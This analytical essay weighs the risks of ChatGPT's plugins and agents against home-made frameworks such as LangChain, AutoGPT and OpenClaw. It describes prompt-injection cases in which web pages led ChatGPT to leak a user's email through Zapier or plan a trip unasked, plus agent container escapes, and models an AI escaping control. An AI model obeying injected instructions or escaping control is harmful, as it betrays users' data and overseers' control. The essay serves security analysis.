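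Every question has one short answer, so marking is automatic. The answers are not supposed to appear online in plain text, which makes them hard to memorise. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions take several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and level 3 questions can take any number of tools and steps.

The researchers gave the questions to GPT-4 alone, to AutoGPT running on GPT-4, and to GPT-4 with ChatGPT's official tools and plugins. These are the percentages each got right:

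| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Humans | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Over all the questions, this works out at about 15% for GPT-4 with plugins, 5% for AutoGPT and 4% for GPT-4 alone. Humans got 92%. AutoGPT's 0.4% at level 2 is one correct answer out of 245 questions, and GPT-4 did better there without tools. AutoGPT took 7.6 minutes on average to answer a level 1 question, while ChatGPT with plugins took about 40 seconds.

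This is a clear result for someone choosing between the two in late 2023. It also counts against the strongest form of the sceptics' second premise, because one way of connecting the same model to the web worked much better than the other. The test was not obviously biased against AutoGPT, since one of the paper's authors worked there.

The comparison does not show that OpenAI's training made the difference. AutoGPT had to choose its own tools, whereas the researchers chose either the code-running mode or up to three plugins for ChatGPT, based on their best guess about what each question needed. They often picked a link reader, a web browser and a calculator of some kind. Mialon and colleagues therefore call the plugin score an "oracle" estimate, meaning what GPT-4 might achieve if something chose its tools well every time. Wolfram thought ChatGPT had learned when to use a tool, but humans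 made much of that decision in this test.

Plugins also changed or disappeared from the store during the study, and OpenAI withdrew its own browser for a time because it could get around paywalls. GPT-4 with plugins had no API, so the researchers typed the questions into ChatGPT by hand, and nobody can now repeat the test exactly. The researchers also suspected that AutoGPT did poorly because of its prompts and settings. If so, a better-written scaffold might have closed some of the gap without any training.

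The examples of ChatGPT using tools don't settle the question either. When asked for the colours of the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*, ChatGPT searched for the object, learned that it was a parachute, then searched for the parachute's colour and answered correctly. This ability to refine a search impressed the researchers. But in 2022 Yao and colleagues had already shown that prompting alone could get PaLM to adjust its plan when a search went wrong.

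### When API users got the training too

ChatGPT's training advantage did not last long. In June 2023, less than three months after announcing plugins, OpenAI added function calling to its API. It released new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had fine-tuned to recognise when to call a function and to write the call correctly. Developers still could not change GPT-4's weights, but they no longer had to in order to use a version trained to call functions.

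A commenter on Mowshowitz's post had similarly argued that the big news was a GPT-4 that could fluently use whatever tools its instructions described, and that plugins were just the demonstration. After June, a third-party framework could run on a model that its developer had trained to use tools, so comparing official products with home-made ones no longer compared training with prompting.

Later training also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task with real tools, something scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. The model can then find methods that were not in the examples it learned to copy. WebGPT had used a version of this in 2021, with human judgements as the score. By April 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to teach two of its main models, o3 and o4-mini, how and when to use tools, and it sold both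 through the API.

### How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold?

If the model's maker now does most of the training, perhaps it hardly matters who writes the scaffold, the program around the model. One result seems to support this. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran many models through the same tests in different scaffolds. On 165 GAIA questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one scaffold and 49.7% in another.

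That pair is unusual. The first scaffold was Open Deep Research, a research agent from the AI company Hugging Face. The second was a general-purpose agent that the researchers built themselves, with web search, a Python interpreter, a command line and a few other tools. They tested nine models or settings in both ("high" and "low" refer to how much a model reasons before it answers):

| Model | Open Deep Research (%) | General-purpose agent (%) |
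|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| o4-mini, high | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| o4-mini, low | 47.9 | 58.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0 | 56.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 35.8 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 | 32.7 |

Changing the scaffold typically changed a score by about 10 points, and in two cases by more than 27. Neither scaffold was better for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far higher with the general-purpose agent, but Claude Opus 4, from the same company, scored far lower with it.

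A rough calculation attributes a little under two-thirds of the variance in these 18 scores to the model, only about 5% to the scaffold, and nearly a third to the pairing of the two. The last share includes luck, because Kapoor and colleagues could afford only a single run for most combinations. The figures would change with other models or tests, but on this evidence the model matters most, and a badly matched scaffold can still lower its score a lot.

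The same thing happened to a model that OpenAI had trained for tools. In Open Deep Research, o3 scored 32.7% on GAIA, well behind GPT-4.1. But on AssistantBench, a set of slow web-research tasks, o3 led with 38.8% to GPT-4.1's 17.4% in a scaffold called Browser-Use. One possible reason is that when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that many scaffolds relied on, and developers had to rewrite their code. The researchers fixed the problems they found, but a scaffold that suits one model can easily cause problems for another.

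Their records of what the agents did contain many such accidents. On three of the tests, the agent had run into something like a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The models also made many errors themselves. On two tests, of scientific programming and of reproducing published research, agents almost always made at least one failed tool call per task, even when they succeeded. Those that corrected a mistake partway through were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. So after years of tool training, models still did not call tools perfectly, and being able to recover still mattered a great deal.

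Outsiders could also gain a lot by building a scaffold for a single task. On the test of reproducing published research, a scaffold designed for it beat the general-purpose agent in 9 of 12 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, scored 51.1% with the specialised scaffold and 35.6% with the general one. On a set of software repairs, the specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. This gives the sceptics some support, because it means a determined outsider with API access can do better than a general-purpose connection, whoever makes it.

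Adding tools did not always help. On the scientific programming test, GPT-4.1 solved four of 65 problems without tools and one with them, while o3 improved from three to six. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they are consistent with tools helping only when the model can use them well.

GPT-4.1's score of 50% in a third-party scaffold is also far above the 15% that GPT-4 scored with official plugins in 2023. Better models probably account for most of the rise, since the three weakest models in the table stayed below 40% in both scaffolds. Part of the rise may come from agents finding the answers online, which they sometimes do, because the later study used only questions whose answers are public. The researchers caught agents doing this eight times on AssistantBench.

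These models are now more than a year old, and third parties built both scaffolds in the GAIA comparison. The 2023 study included an official product, but humans chose its tools. To test the sceptics' second premise, a study would have to run one model through the same tasks in its maker's own product and in a good third-party scaffold, with the model choosing the tools in both, and neither study did this.

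## How much difference does the number of users make?

The number of users matters a lot for accidents and for attacks on ordinary people. It matters little for harm caused by skilled criminals, who could already build what they needed, and perhaps not at all for a model so dangerous that one connection to the internet would be enough for it to cause harm. So the sceptics' third step, that a release adds risk only if it adds something new, holds for only some harms.

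A capability exists as soon as one person has it. Its reach is the number of people who use it or are exposed to it. Willison's short program existed before OpenAI's launch, but only people who could run Python benefited from it or were harmed by it.

### A simple model

To see why reach matters, multiply two numbers:

expected incidents per year = people exposed × incidents per person per year

In an invented example, 50,000 people use home-made connections, and each year 0.2% of them have a harmful incident, such as an agent deleting their files or leaking their email. That is 100 incidents. The official product has a rate of only 0.1%, but with 2 million subscribers it has 2,000 incidents. That is 20 times as many, even though each subscriber faces half the risk of someone with a home-made connection.

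The official product has 40 times as many users, so to cause only 100 incidents, its rate would have to be 0.005%, one-fortieth of the home-made rate. Counting people who switch barely helps the sceptics. If the official product's 2 million users included all 50,000 home-made users, their old incidents would disappear, and the launch would add 1,900 incidents instead of 2,000.

They would do better to question the figure of 2 million subscribers, because the comparison depends heavily on how many people used the tools. If only 5% of subscribers ever turned them on, 100,000 people would be exposed and the official product would cause 100 incidents, no more than the home-made connections.

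The model treats every incident as equally bad and leaves out benefits, which also grow with the number of users. It also holds the incident rate fixed, although attackers choose their targets. An attacker may not bother to write a malicious web page aimed at 50,000 people with different prompts and programs, but has more reason to if 2 million people use the same product and one trick works on all of them. In that case, incidents would rise faster than the number of users.

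### How many people used each route in 2023?

None of the usual figures is a count of people who had connected a model to tools, so each is only a rough substitute. Neowin (2023) reported an estimate of ChatGPT's audience that the bank UBS had made from web-traffic data and OpenAI had not confirmed. The subscriber figure in *ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions Are Raking Hundreds of Millions in Cash for OpenAI* (2023) is also an outside estimate, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the November figures at the company's first developer conference, according to CIO Dive. The LangChain figures come from *LangChain* (Yuan, 2025), a profile for investors, and the number of plugins in May comes from VentureBeat.

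| Date in 2023 | Figure | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| January | 100 million ChatGPT users | Any use of tools, since ChatGPT had none |
| February | 5,000 GitHub stars for LangChain | How many people ran it |
| March | 12 third-party plugins | How many people used them |
| April | 18,000 GitHub stars for LangChain | How many people ran it |
| May | More than 70 third-party plugins | How many people used them |
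| September | Over 2 million ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the US | How many turned on browsing or plugins |
| November | 100 million weekly ChatGPT users | How many had a paid plan, and so had tools |
| November | Over 2 million developers on OpenAI's API | How many gave a model tools |

GitHub is a website where programmers share code and can bookmark a project by starring it. Starring takes one click, and many people star projects they never install, while others use a project for years without starring it. AutoGPT's users had few results to show, so the gap between how many people starred it and how many used it was probably even wider.

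Download counts aren't a good measure of the number of users either. According to Yuan, LangChain had 28 million downloads a month by December 2024, but a company's servers may download the package again each time they rebuild its software, so a single project can account for thousands of downloads.

OpenAI had about 2 million developers, roughly as many as Andreessen Horowitz's estimate of its American subscribers. Most of these developers were probably not building agents, though. When OpenAI (2023) used the same figure to advertise its conference, it was counting people who used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, the image generator DALL·E or the speech-recognition model Whisper, so the figure included developers who used Whisper just to transcribe interviews.

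On the other hand, one developer can build a product for thousands of people who can't program. Fortune (2023) noted in October that users who wanted a model with current knowledge of the web had been able to get it from third-party extensions or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. So ordinary people also had some access to web-connected models already, and some of those who tried ChatGPT's browser had used one before. Sceptics who cite Bing Chat have to change their argument, though, because it was an official product from a very large company. It shows that OpenAI was not the first company to offer web access to the public, but not that API access had already provided it.

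The dates matter too. OpenAI kept to its waiting list for seven weeks and did not offer browsing and plugins to all Plus subscribers until 12 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Until then, the official tools may well have had fewer users than the home-made ones. (The entry for 23 March is also the likely source of the phrase about an "experimental model" that Mowshowitz's reader attributed to the announcement.)

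### Did subscribers use the plugins?

The number of users apparently doesn't make much difference, except for the browser. The best-known evidence is a remark by Altman that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning too few customers wanted them for them to succeed. The remark is second-hand, from an online account of a meeting with Altman. The publisher later took the account down, at OpenAI's request according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*.

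Rickard summarised the account in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* and reported that Altman thought plugins lacked product-market fit "outside of the browsing plugin", an exception that Gizmodo left out. Altman also said that plugins would not come to the API soon, contrary to OpenAI's original plan.

Willison's habits fit this closely. In his own *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, a short comment on Rickard's post, he wrote that he used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had not found a third-party plugin that he kept using. He liked Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't will find it hard to steer a model towards it by chatting.

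Developers kept building plugins anyway. OpenAI's final count was slightly over 1,000 in the store, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* (2024). Gizmodo wrote of "thousands", which may include plugins that never got into the store. Either count is evidence that developers hoped for users, but little evidence that they got any. OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen in November 2023 and stopped users from starting new conversations with them on 19 March 2024, four days short of a year after announcing them.

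Low use supports the sceptics' conclusion but not their argument for it. If hardly anyone used the Instacart plugin, hardly anyone had an accident with it, so the launch of third-party plugins probably did add little risk in 2023. But a completely new kind of tool that nobody wanted would also have added little risk, so low use doesn't support the claim that API access had already made the difference. OpenAI also didn't know in March that plugins would disappoint. A company deciding whether to launch something has to consider the use it expects, and OpenAI was hoping for a lot.

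The exception for browsing is also large. A subscriber who browsed every day but never ordered groceries was still exposed to prompt injection from any page the browser opened.

Some reasons for low use were also temporary. Rickard suggested that GPT-4 often picked the wrong plugin or could not reliably use several in a row. If those problems put people off, better models would bring them back, and exposure would rise again.

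### Skill, trust and default settings

In March 2023, people who connected a language model to outside tools themselves usually had to open an API account, install Python and run a program from a terminal, and each step excluded others who might have tried. ChatGPT Plus subscribers only had to pay $20 a month and change a few settings. OpenAI presented this easier access as an advantage, writing that its code interpreter could "open the benefits of programming to new audiences".

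New audiences may also have more accidents per person. Programmers who wrote their own loop know roughly what it can do, because they chose its tools, and they can read the code the model writes before running it. Someone who has never programmed may not notice that the model has dropped half the rows in a spreadsheet. In the worked example, the official product had half the incident rate of home-made versions. That rate may be too low, because a safer product can still have more incidents per person if its users are less able to spot trouble.

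People are also more likely to trust an official feature. Most would hesitate to give their email password to a stranger's program from GitHub, but would think much less about connecting their email to ChatGPT through a menu that OpenAI had put there. With third-party plugins, some of this trust was misplaced. MIT Sloan, the business school, warned in its guide to the plugin store that OpenAI had not directly verified the outside services. Users could easily miss this in a store that opened inside ChatGPT.

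The default settings probably matter most, because they decide whether a person has to choose a tool at all. The history of web access in ChatGPT, from the release notes and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), shows how that choice gradually disappeared:

| Date | How people got web access in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | They joined a waiting list |
| 12 May 2023 | They paid for Plus and turned on a beta setting |
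| 3 July 2023 | They couldn't, because OpenAI had switched browsing off |
| 27 September 2023 | They paid for Plus and turned on the beta setting again |
| 17 October 2023 | They paid for Plus or Enterprise and picked browsing from a menu |
| 31 October 2024 | They paid for Plus or Team, and ChatGPT decided when to search |
| 16 December 2024 | They logged in to any account, and ChatGPT decided |
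| 5 February 2025 | They opened ChatGPT, even without an account, and ChatGPT decided |

In May 2023, people had to turn on a setting before ChatGPT could expose them to malicious web pages. By February 2025, asking about the weather could be enough. OpenAI had improved the search feature, but a model had been able to read the web throughout. The big change was in reach, from some fraction of paying subscribers to anyone who used ChatGPT in the regions where OpenAI offered it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put that audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

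OpenAI is now widening access to agents that do much more than read. In September 2026 it introduced dots, assistants that keep working between conversations. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, they can browse, send emails and make purchases, depending on what the user lets them connect to. At first, they were for customers on expensive plans, and they were off by default on the Enterprise plan. Nine weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they were available to Plus subscribers worldwide and "enabled by default" on Enterprise.

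Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers by then. That is an upper limit on how many subscribers could have a dot. The number who do is probably far lower, because the total includes cheaper plans without dots and many subscribers on the other plans will never set one up.

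Better figures exist for two other agents: Codex, which writes software, and ChatGPT Work, which does office tasks. Codex had under 1 million weekly users in February 2026 and 5 million in early June, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. On 9 July, OpenAI moved Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, and within days the two together had 8 million weekly users. By the end of September they had over 35 million, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

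Putting an agent inside an app that people already have open surely helped, but OpenAI released a stronger model on the same day, so it's hard to separate the two effects. And 35 million is only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so most people who use the chatbot still don't use these agents in a given week.

Outside developers' programs have grown too. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. As with downloads, nobody can work out the number of people from that figure, because one busy agent may use more tokens than thousands of people asking for recipes.

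### Three kinds of harm

How much all this matters depends on what might go wrong.

"It was already possible" is a good answer to concerns about deliberate misuse by experts. If 500 fraudsters who can program have already connected a model to their own email software, there will still be 500 of them after the official launch, with the same powers, though the launch might save them an afternoon's work. OpenAI's 2 million developers show that the necessary skill was not rare, and a criminal gang needs only one member who has it.

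The answer is less convincing for people who want to commit fraud but can't program. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and one in a hundred starts once the tool is a few clicks away. The launch then adds 100 fraudsters to the original 500. These numbers are also invented, and the real ones could be much lower, since a would-be fraudster could already pay a programmer or send chatbot-written emails by hand. OpenAI warned about bad actors without saying whether it meant skilled or unskilled ones, and the sceptics' argument is much stronger for the skilled ones.

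The simple model applies directly to accidents and attacks that hit ordinary users, and the number of users can easily outweigh an improvement in safety. A subscriber still loses money when an agent buys the wrong plane ticket, even if a programmer could have made the same mistake a year earlier. People who don't use the product can also suffer. An agent that sends emails affects everyone who receives them, so the number of people exposed can be much larger than the number of users.

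**A single dangerous system escaping control.** Suppose a model could copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. The number of incidents then matters less than whether there is ever one. If each connection gives the model a chance *p* of escaping, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one escape from *n* connections is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is one-half, ten connections bring the chance of at least one escape to 99.9%, and another 2 million make practically no difference. If *p* is one in ten million, 50,000 home-made connections give a chance of about 0.5%, and 2 million official ones give about 18%. The claim that one connection is enough therefore assumes that *p* is high. If escape is possible but very unlikely in any one case, the number of users still matters.

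The chances are not independent, though, because every connection runs the same model. If one copy is able and inclined to escape, the others probably are too. The early connections therefore matter more, since they nearly show whether the model is one that escapes. But differences between users make additional users matter more. If a model escapes only when somebody gives it both an unusually reckless instruction and an unusually powerful set of tools, a million more users bring a million more chances for that to happen.

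Mowshowitz's conditional statement about GPT-4 applies when *p* is high, in which case the number of Plus subscribers would hardly have mattered. But GPT-4 was too weak for *p* to be that high, so the practical danger in 2023 came from ordinary accidents and attacks, which increase with the number of users.

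## Were the official connections safer than home-made ones?

The browser and code interpreter, which OpenAI ran itself, were safer than most home-made versions. The third-party plugins were not clearly safer. OpenAI left much of the plugins' security to the companies that built them. Within two months of the announcement, a researcher showed that a malicious web page could make ChatGPT give away a user's email.

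If the official tools were safer than home-made ones, that could help the sceptics' case. The launch might even have lowered the total risk if people also gave up their home-made tools to use the official ones, but there is little evidence that they did.

### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI stopped its browser from filling in forms by limiting it to GET requests, the kind browsers normally use to ask for a page. A malicious page that manipulated the model therefore could not make it place an order through the browser. OpenAI wrote that the limit "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some risks. Even a GET request sends information to a server, because it includes the address of the requested page.

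OpenAI also ran the browser in a service separate from the rest of its systems and used Bing's safe mode to filter search results. Other precautions, such as a cap on traffic to websites, protected the sites more than the users.

Of the official tools, the code interpreter had the biggest safety advantage over home-made ones because it ran in a closed, offline environment. If its code mistakenly deleted every file it could find, the user lost only the copies uploaded for that conversation. In LangChain's terminal, the same mistake could delete the originals and many other files. A careful programmer could also build a closed environment, but had to recognize the need for one.

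Before launching plugins, OpenAI had its staff and outside collaborators look for ways to abuse them (red-teaming). They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send spam and fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI used these findings to restrict risky behaviour. Someone releasing a free package in his spare time, as Chase did with LangChain, is unlikely to have had that kind of help.

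The findings are also awkward for OpenAI, because they include almost exactly what went wrong two months later.

### The trouble with Zapier

Dalrymple, posting as davidad, contrasted OpenAI's caution over the interpreter with its openness to Zapier's 5,000 apps. OpenAI's announcement contains a partial answer. The company called the offline interpreter "the right initial tradeoff" and described plugins as a "safety-first" way to connect its models to the outside world.

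The reasoning is presumably that code with an internet connection can send anything anywhere, while a plugin can do only what its maker has listed and its user has allowed. That is a real restriction for OpenTable, which books restaurants, but Zapier's list was so long that it restricted very little. One person who replied to Dalrymple estimated a 40% chance that somebody would build a way to access code through Zapier within a couple of weeks.

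On 19 May, a week after OpenAI opened plugins to all Plus subscribers, *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (Willison, 2023) linked to a simpler attack, demonstrated by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It was the first working example Willison had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through plugins.

*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, describes an attack on a user who had connected Zapier to their email and was also using WebPilot, another company's plugin for reading web pages. The user asked ChatGPT to read a page that contained an attacker's instructions. ChatGPT followed them, fetched the user's latest email through Zapier and sent a summary of it to the attacker.

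Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone without it. ChatGPT had permission to read the email, but whoever wrote the web page did not. The limits on OpenAI's own browser made no difference because WebPilot did the browsing.

A reporter reproduced a milder version for Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. He added a line about flights to Hawaii to a copy of an article, then asked ChatGPT to summarise the copy. ChatGPT wrote the summary and then started planning the trip without asking permission.

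Zapier quickly added a step requiring the user to confirm the action. Rehberger thought that one plugin should not be able to trigger another by default, and complained that plugin developers had little or no guidance on which threats they had to handle themselves. By September, OpenAI's store rules forbade plugins from acting without confirmation, but Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI did not enforce the rule consistently.

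A home-made agent with LangChain's Zapier connection could also read untrusted text and act on private accounts, so the sceptics are right that the official connections didn't create a new kind of danger. But it's hard to credit OpenAI with making a safer version, since Zapier had to add the missing check.

### Agents on people's own computers

Prompt injection also worked on home-made agents, and attackers could often gain more from them, because the model's output might run as code on the user's machine.

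MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, dates from 5 April, less than two weeks after the plugin announcement. It describes a flaw in a LangChain component that did sums by running Python code the model had written. Anyone who could insert text into the calculation could make the computer run code of their choice. The American cybersecurity agency CISA later rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, but recorded no exploitation. In August, GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) listed another flaw with the same effect, again partly in how LangChain handled mathematics.

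AutoGPT had similar problems. Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) showed in June that a malicious website could get it to run an attacker's code when the user had only asked for a summary. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273*, from a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how, in some set-ups, code inside the container meant to confine AutoGPT could take over the whole computer the next time the user started the program. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* describes a related flaw and suggests running AutoGPT in a virtual machine, or another environment where damaged files would not matter much. The developers fixed both flaws in version 0.4.3.

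In one respect AutoGPT was more cautious than ChatGPT. By default it asked the user to approve each command, while ChatGPT would start looking for flights because of instructions in an article. But Positive Security found ways to mislead users into approving something harmful, and users who got tired of approving commands could turn on "continuous mode" to skip that step. The project openly called itself an experiment and told users that they were responsible for whatever it did, but these disclaimers didn't make anyone's computer safer.

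Other frameworks were no better. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites an investigation that found 13 flaws in six frameworks, 12 of which let an attacker run code remotely. The same investigators found that 17 of the 51 applications they tested were vulnerable. A third is a lot, but people looking for flaws don't usually choose their targets at random, so the share among all applications may be lower.

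### A thousand plugins, tested from outside

The broadest evidence on the official plugins comes from *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024), in which Yan, Wan and colleagues examined all 1,038 plugins in OpenAI's store. They collected the listings between November 2023, when the store stopped taking new plugins, and April 2024, when it closed. For each plugin, they looked for the configuration file its developer had written for OpenAI and compared it with the information shown to users in the store. They then sent requests to the plugins' services from outside ChatGPT to see which would respond.

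| Weakness | Number of plugins |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could read the configuration file | 368 |
| The service answered requests from outside ChatGPT | 173 of 332 tested |
| The file and the store gave different names, descriptions or legal links | 69 |
| The link to the plugin's legal terms did not work | 271 |

Some of these findings are less serious than they sound. OpenAI told developers to put the configuration file at a standard address on their own site, so an outsider who reads one learns little unless it contains a secret. Of the 173 services that answered outsiders, 141 did not require a login, which OpenAI's sample file allowed. If a stranger asks a weather plugin about New York, the developer pays a little for the computing and no user is harmed.

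The other 32 are more worrying: 24 were supposed to check who was asking but answered anyway, and eight answered once the researchers added an access token from the configuration file. Together, the 32 make up about one in ten of the services the researchers could test. Yan and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the 69 mismatches came from neglect or deceit. A developer might have forgotten to update a listing, or might have given the model a misleading description so that it would choose the plugin more often.

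OpenAI's response is more informative about the official route than any of the counts. Its security team acknowledged the findings about poorly built plugins but said that fixing the problems was outside its scope. On 9 April 2024, the store's last day, Yan and colleagues retested the eight leaked tokens and found that five still worked.

### Watching and switching off

A central provider has two advantages over scattered home-made programs. It can watch how people use a tool, and it can take the tool away.

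When a tool runs on OpenAI's servers, the company's staff can notice strange patterns across thousands of accounts. They can do some of this for home-made agents too, since each step of an AutoGPT run goes through OpenAI's API, and the company can close an account. But they see only the text the program sends them, not what else it does on the user's computer.

The best example of taking a tool away is OpenAI's decision to turn off ChatGPT's browser on 3 July 2023. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Disables Browse with Bing Beta Over Paywall Issue* (2023), the company had found that the browser might supply the full text of a page if a user asked for it, even when the publisher charged for access. In posts quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* (2023), OpenAI thanked the subscribers testing the feature and wrote, "This is why we started with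 a beta". It kept browsing off for about twelve weeks.

LangChain's developers could not have done this. They could remove the page fetcher from the next version, but copies already installed would keep working. Repairs likewise help only those who install them. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025), a study of 529 reported flaws in 77 projects that developers use to build on language models, identified 63,243 publicly deployed applications with remotely exploitable flaws.

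The power to switch a feature off helps only if the company uses it, as OpenAI did here to protect publishers. OpenAI was less responsive to Rehberger, who reported a flaw on 9 April 2023 that let an attacker's text leak a user's conversation. OpenAI marked the report "won't fix", and he could still demonstrate the flaw in September. ChatGPT subscribers who disagreed with that decision could only accept the flaw or leave, whereas a programmer with a home-made bot could have changed the code.

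### One flaw, many users

Central control also means a single mistake can expose every user. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes one that Carmel's team at the security company Salt found in June 2023. ChatGPT did not properly check that a user had asked to install a plugin. Clicking a link sent by an attacker would add the attacker's plugin to the user's account, where it could receive what the user typed.

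The flaw was in ChatGPT itself, so it didn't matter which plugins a subscriber had picked or how careful their developers had been. But this also meant that OpenAI could protect everyone with one repair, which it made.

With a bot like Cardoso's, by contrast, only its author is likely to notice or fix flaws, but an attacker has little reason to study a bot with one user.

Popular frameworks lose that protection. Carmel's team also found a flaw in PluginLab, a framework that outside developers used to build official plugins, and the flaw affected dozens of plugins. Through one of them, an attacker could have read people's private GitHub code without the victims clicking on anything. Yan and colleagues found a similar clustering, in which one developer, MixerBox, made 18 of the 173 plugins that answered outsiders.

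There is little sign that criminals exploited any of this. The Salt researchers told TechTarget they had seen no evidence that anyone had used the flaws, and PluginLab reported that its users had lost no data. Most of what is known about both routes in 2023 comes from researchers attacking their own accounts. Real thefts may have gone unnoticed, since a victim whose agent quietly forwards an email has no reason to suspect anything.

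Counting published flaws would not show which route was safer either, because a hosted product can have fewer of them than an open-source one without being any safer. LangChain's flaws went into public databases so that users would know to update. OpenAI learned of the installation flaw in July 2023, but Carmel did not publish it until March 2024, after everyone involved had made repairs.

### Did people give up riskier tools?

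Nobody seems to have measured whether people stopped running home-made agents once they had official browsing and the code interpreter. A good study would have followed people who were running such agents in early 2023. Without one, there are only totals and guesses about who the users were.

LangChain and AutoGPT both gained a following that spring, but this is weak evidence that official tools did not replace third-party frameworks, because hardly anyone had access to the official tools yet.

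Someone who had been letting a model write Python on their laptop to draw charts could become safer by switching to the code interpreter. But OpenAI did not offer an agent with access to a user's whole computer, so people who wanted one had no official tool to switch to. The restrictions that made the official tools safer therefore gave the people taking the biggest risks the least reason to switch. Most subscribers had probably never connected a model to anything, so they had no riskier tool to give up.

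The official products therefore seem much more likely to have mostly added to home-made ones than to have replaced them. The code interpreter, at least, was a fairly safe addition.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that spread in early 2026, is a test of whether a third-party framework can reach a mass audience.

The programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). It runs on the user's own device and takes instructions through messaging apps they already have, such as WhatsApp or Telegram. By late August 2026, it had about 388,000 stars on GitHub, and people had made 81,000 copies of the code to modify. GitHub called it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Willison, writing when the project was two months old, called its adoption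 "incredible" given how fiddly it was to set up.

Stars are no better a measure of users here than they were for LangChain. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credited the project with 2 million visitors and "millions of installations" within days. Those figures would mean that nearly every visitor installed it, which is hard to believe. *ASTELD* (2026) gives a more useful figure of about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet. That count leaves out copies hidden behind a home router and may count some people twice, but it suggests at least a few hundred thousand users.

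So a third-party framework can spread well beyond a few enthusiasts, at least once models are good enough to make it worth installing. OpenClaw's audience is still small next to ChatGPT's, with one exposed copy for every 2,400 weekly ChatGPT users.

OpenClaw's security record is poor. *ASTELD* counted more than 100 published warnings about it in the five months after it became popular, nine of them in four days in March. Over 30,000 of the exposed copies had serious security risks, and more than 15,000 had known flaws that could let an attacker run commands on them. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) describes an early flaw that could give an attacker control after one click on a malicious link. It dates from 2 February, just as the project was going viral.

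That resembles the flaw Salt found in ChatGPT, which also took one click, but the consequences were worse. The ChatGPT flaw let an attacker add a plugin to the victim's account, while the OpenClaw flaw could give an attacker access to a program that can run other software on the machine, which *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) calls "broad host-level capabilities". Steinberger and the other maintainers could publish a fix, but they couldn't install it for everyone or shut down copies whose owners had lost interest.

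OpenClaw also has its own version of plugins, called skills, which are checked less strictly than OpenAI's plugins were. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that anyone can upload a skill to the project's marketplace. The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and install other skills by itself. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a finding by the network company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. That figure is not comparable with those for ChatGPT's plugins, because Cisco was looking for different things than Yan and colleagues were.

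The maintainers do not regard all of this as a flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), a July warning, notes that OpenClaw treats installed plugins as trusted unless a separate limit applies. That rule is reasonable for a programmer who reads the code first, but much less so for a newcomer or an agent that picks its own skills.

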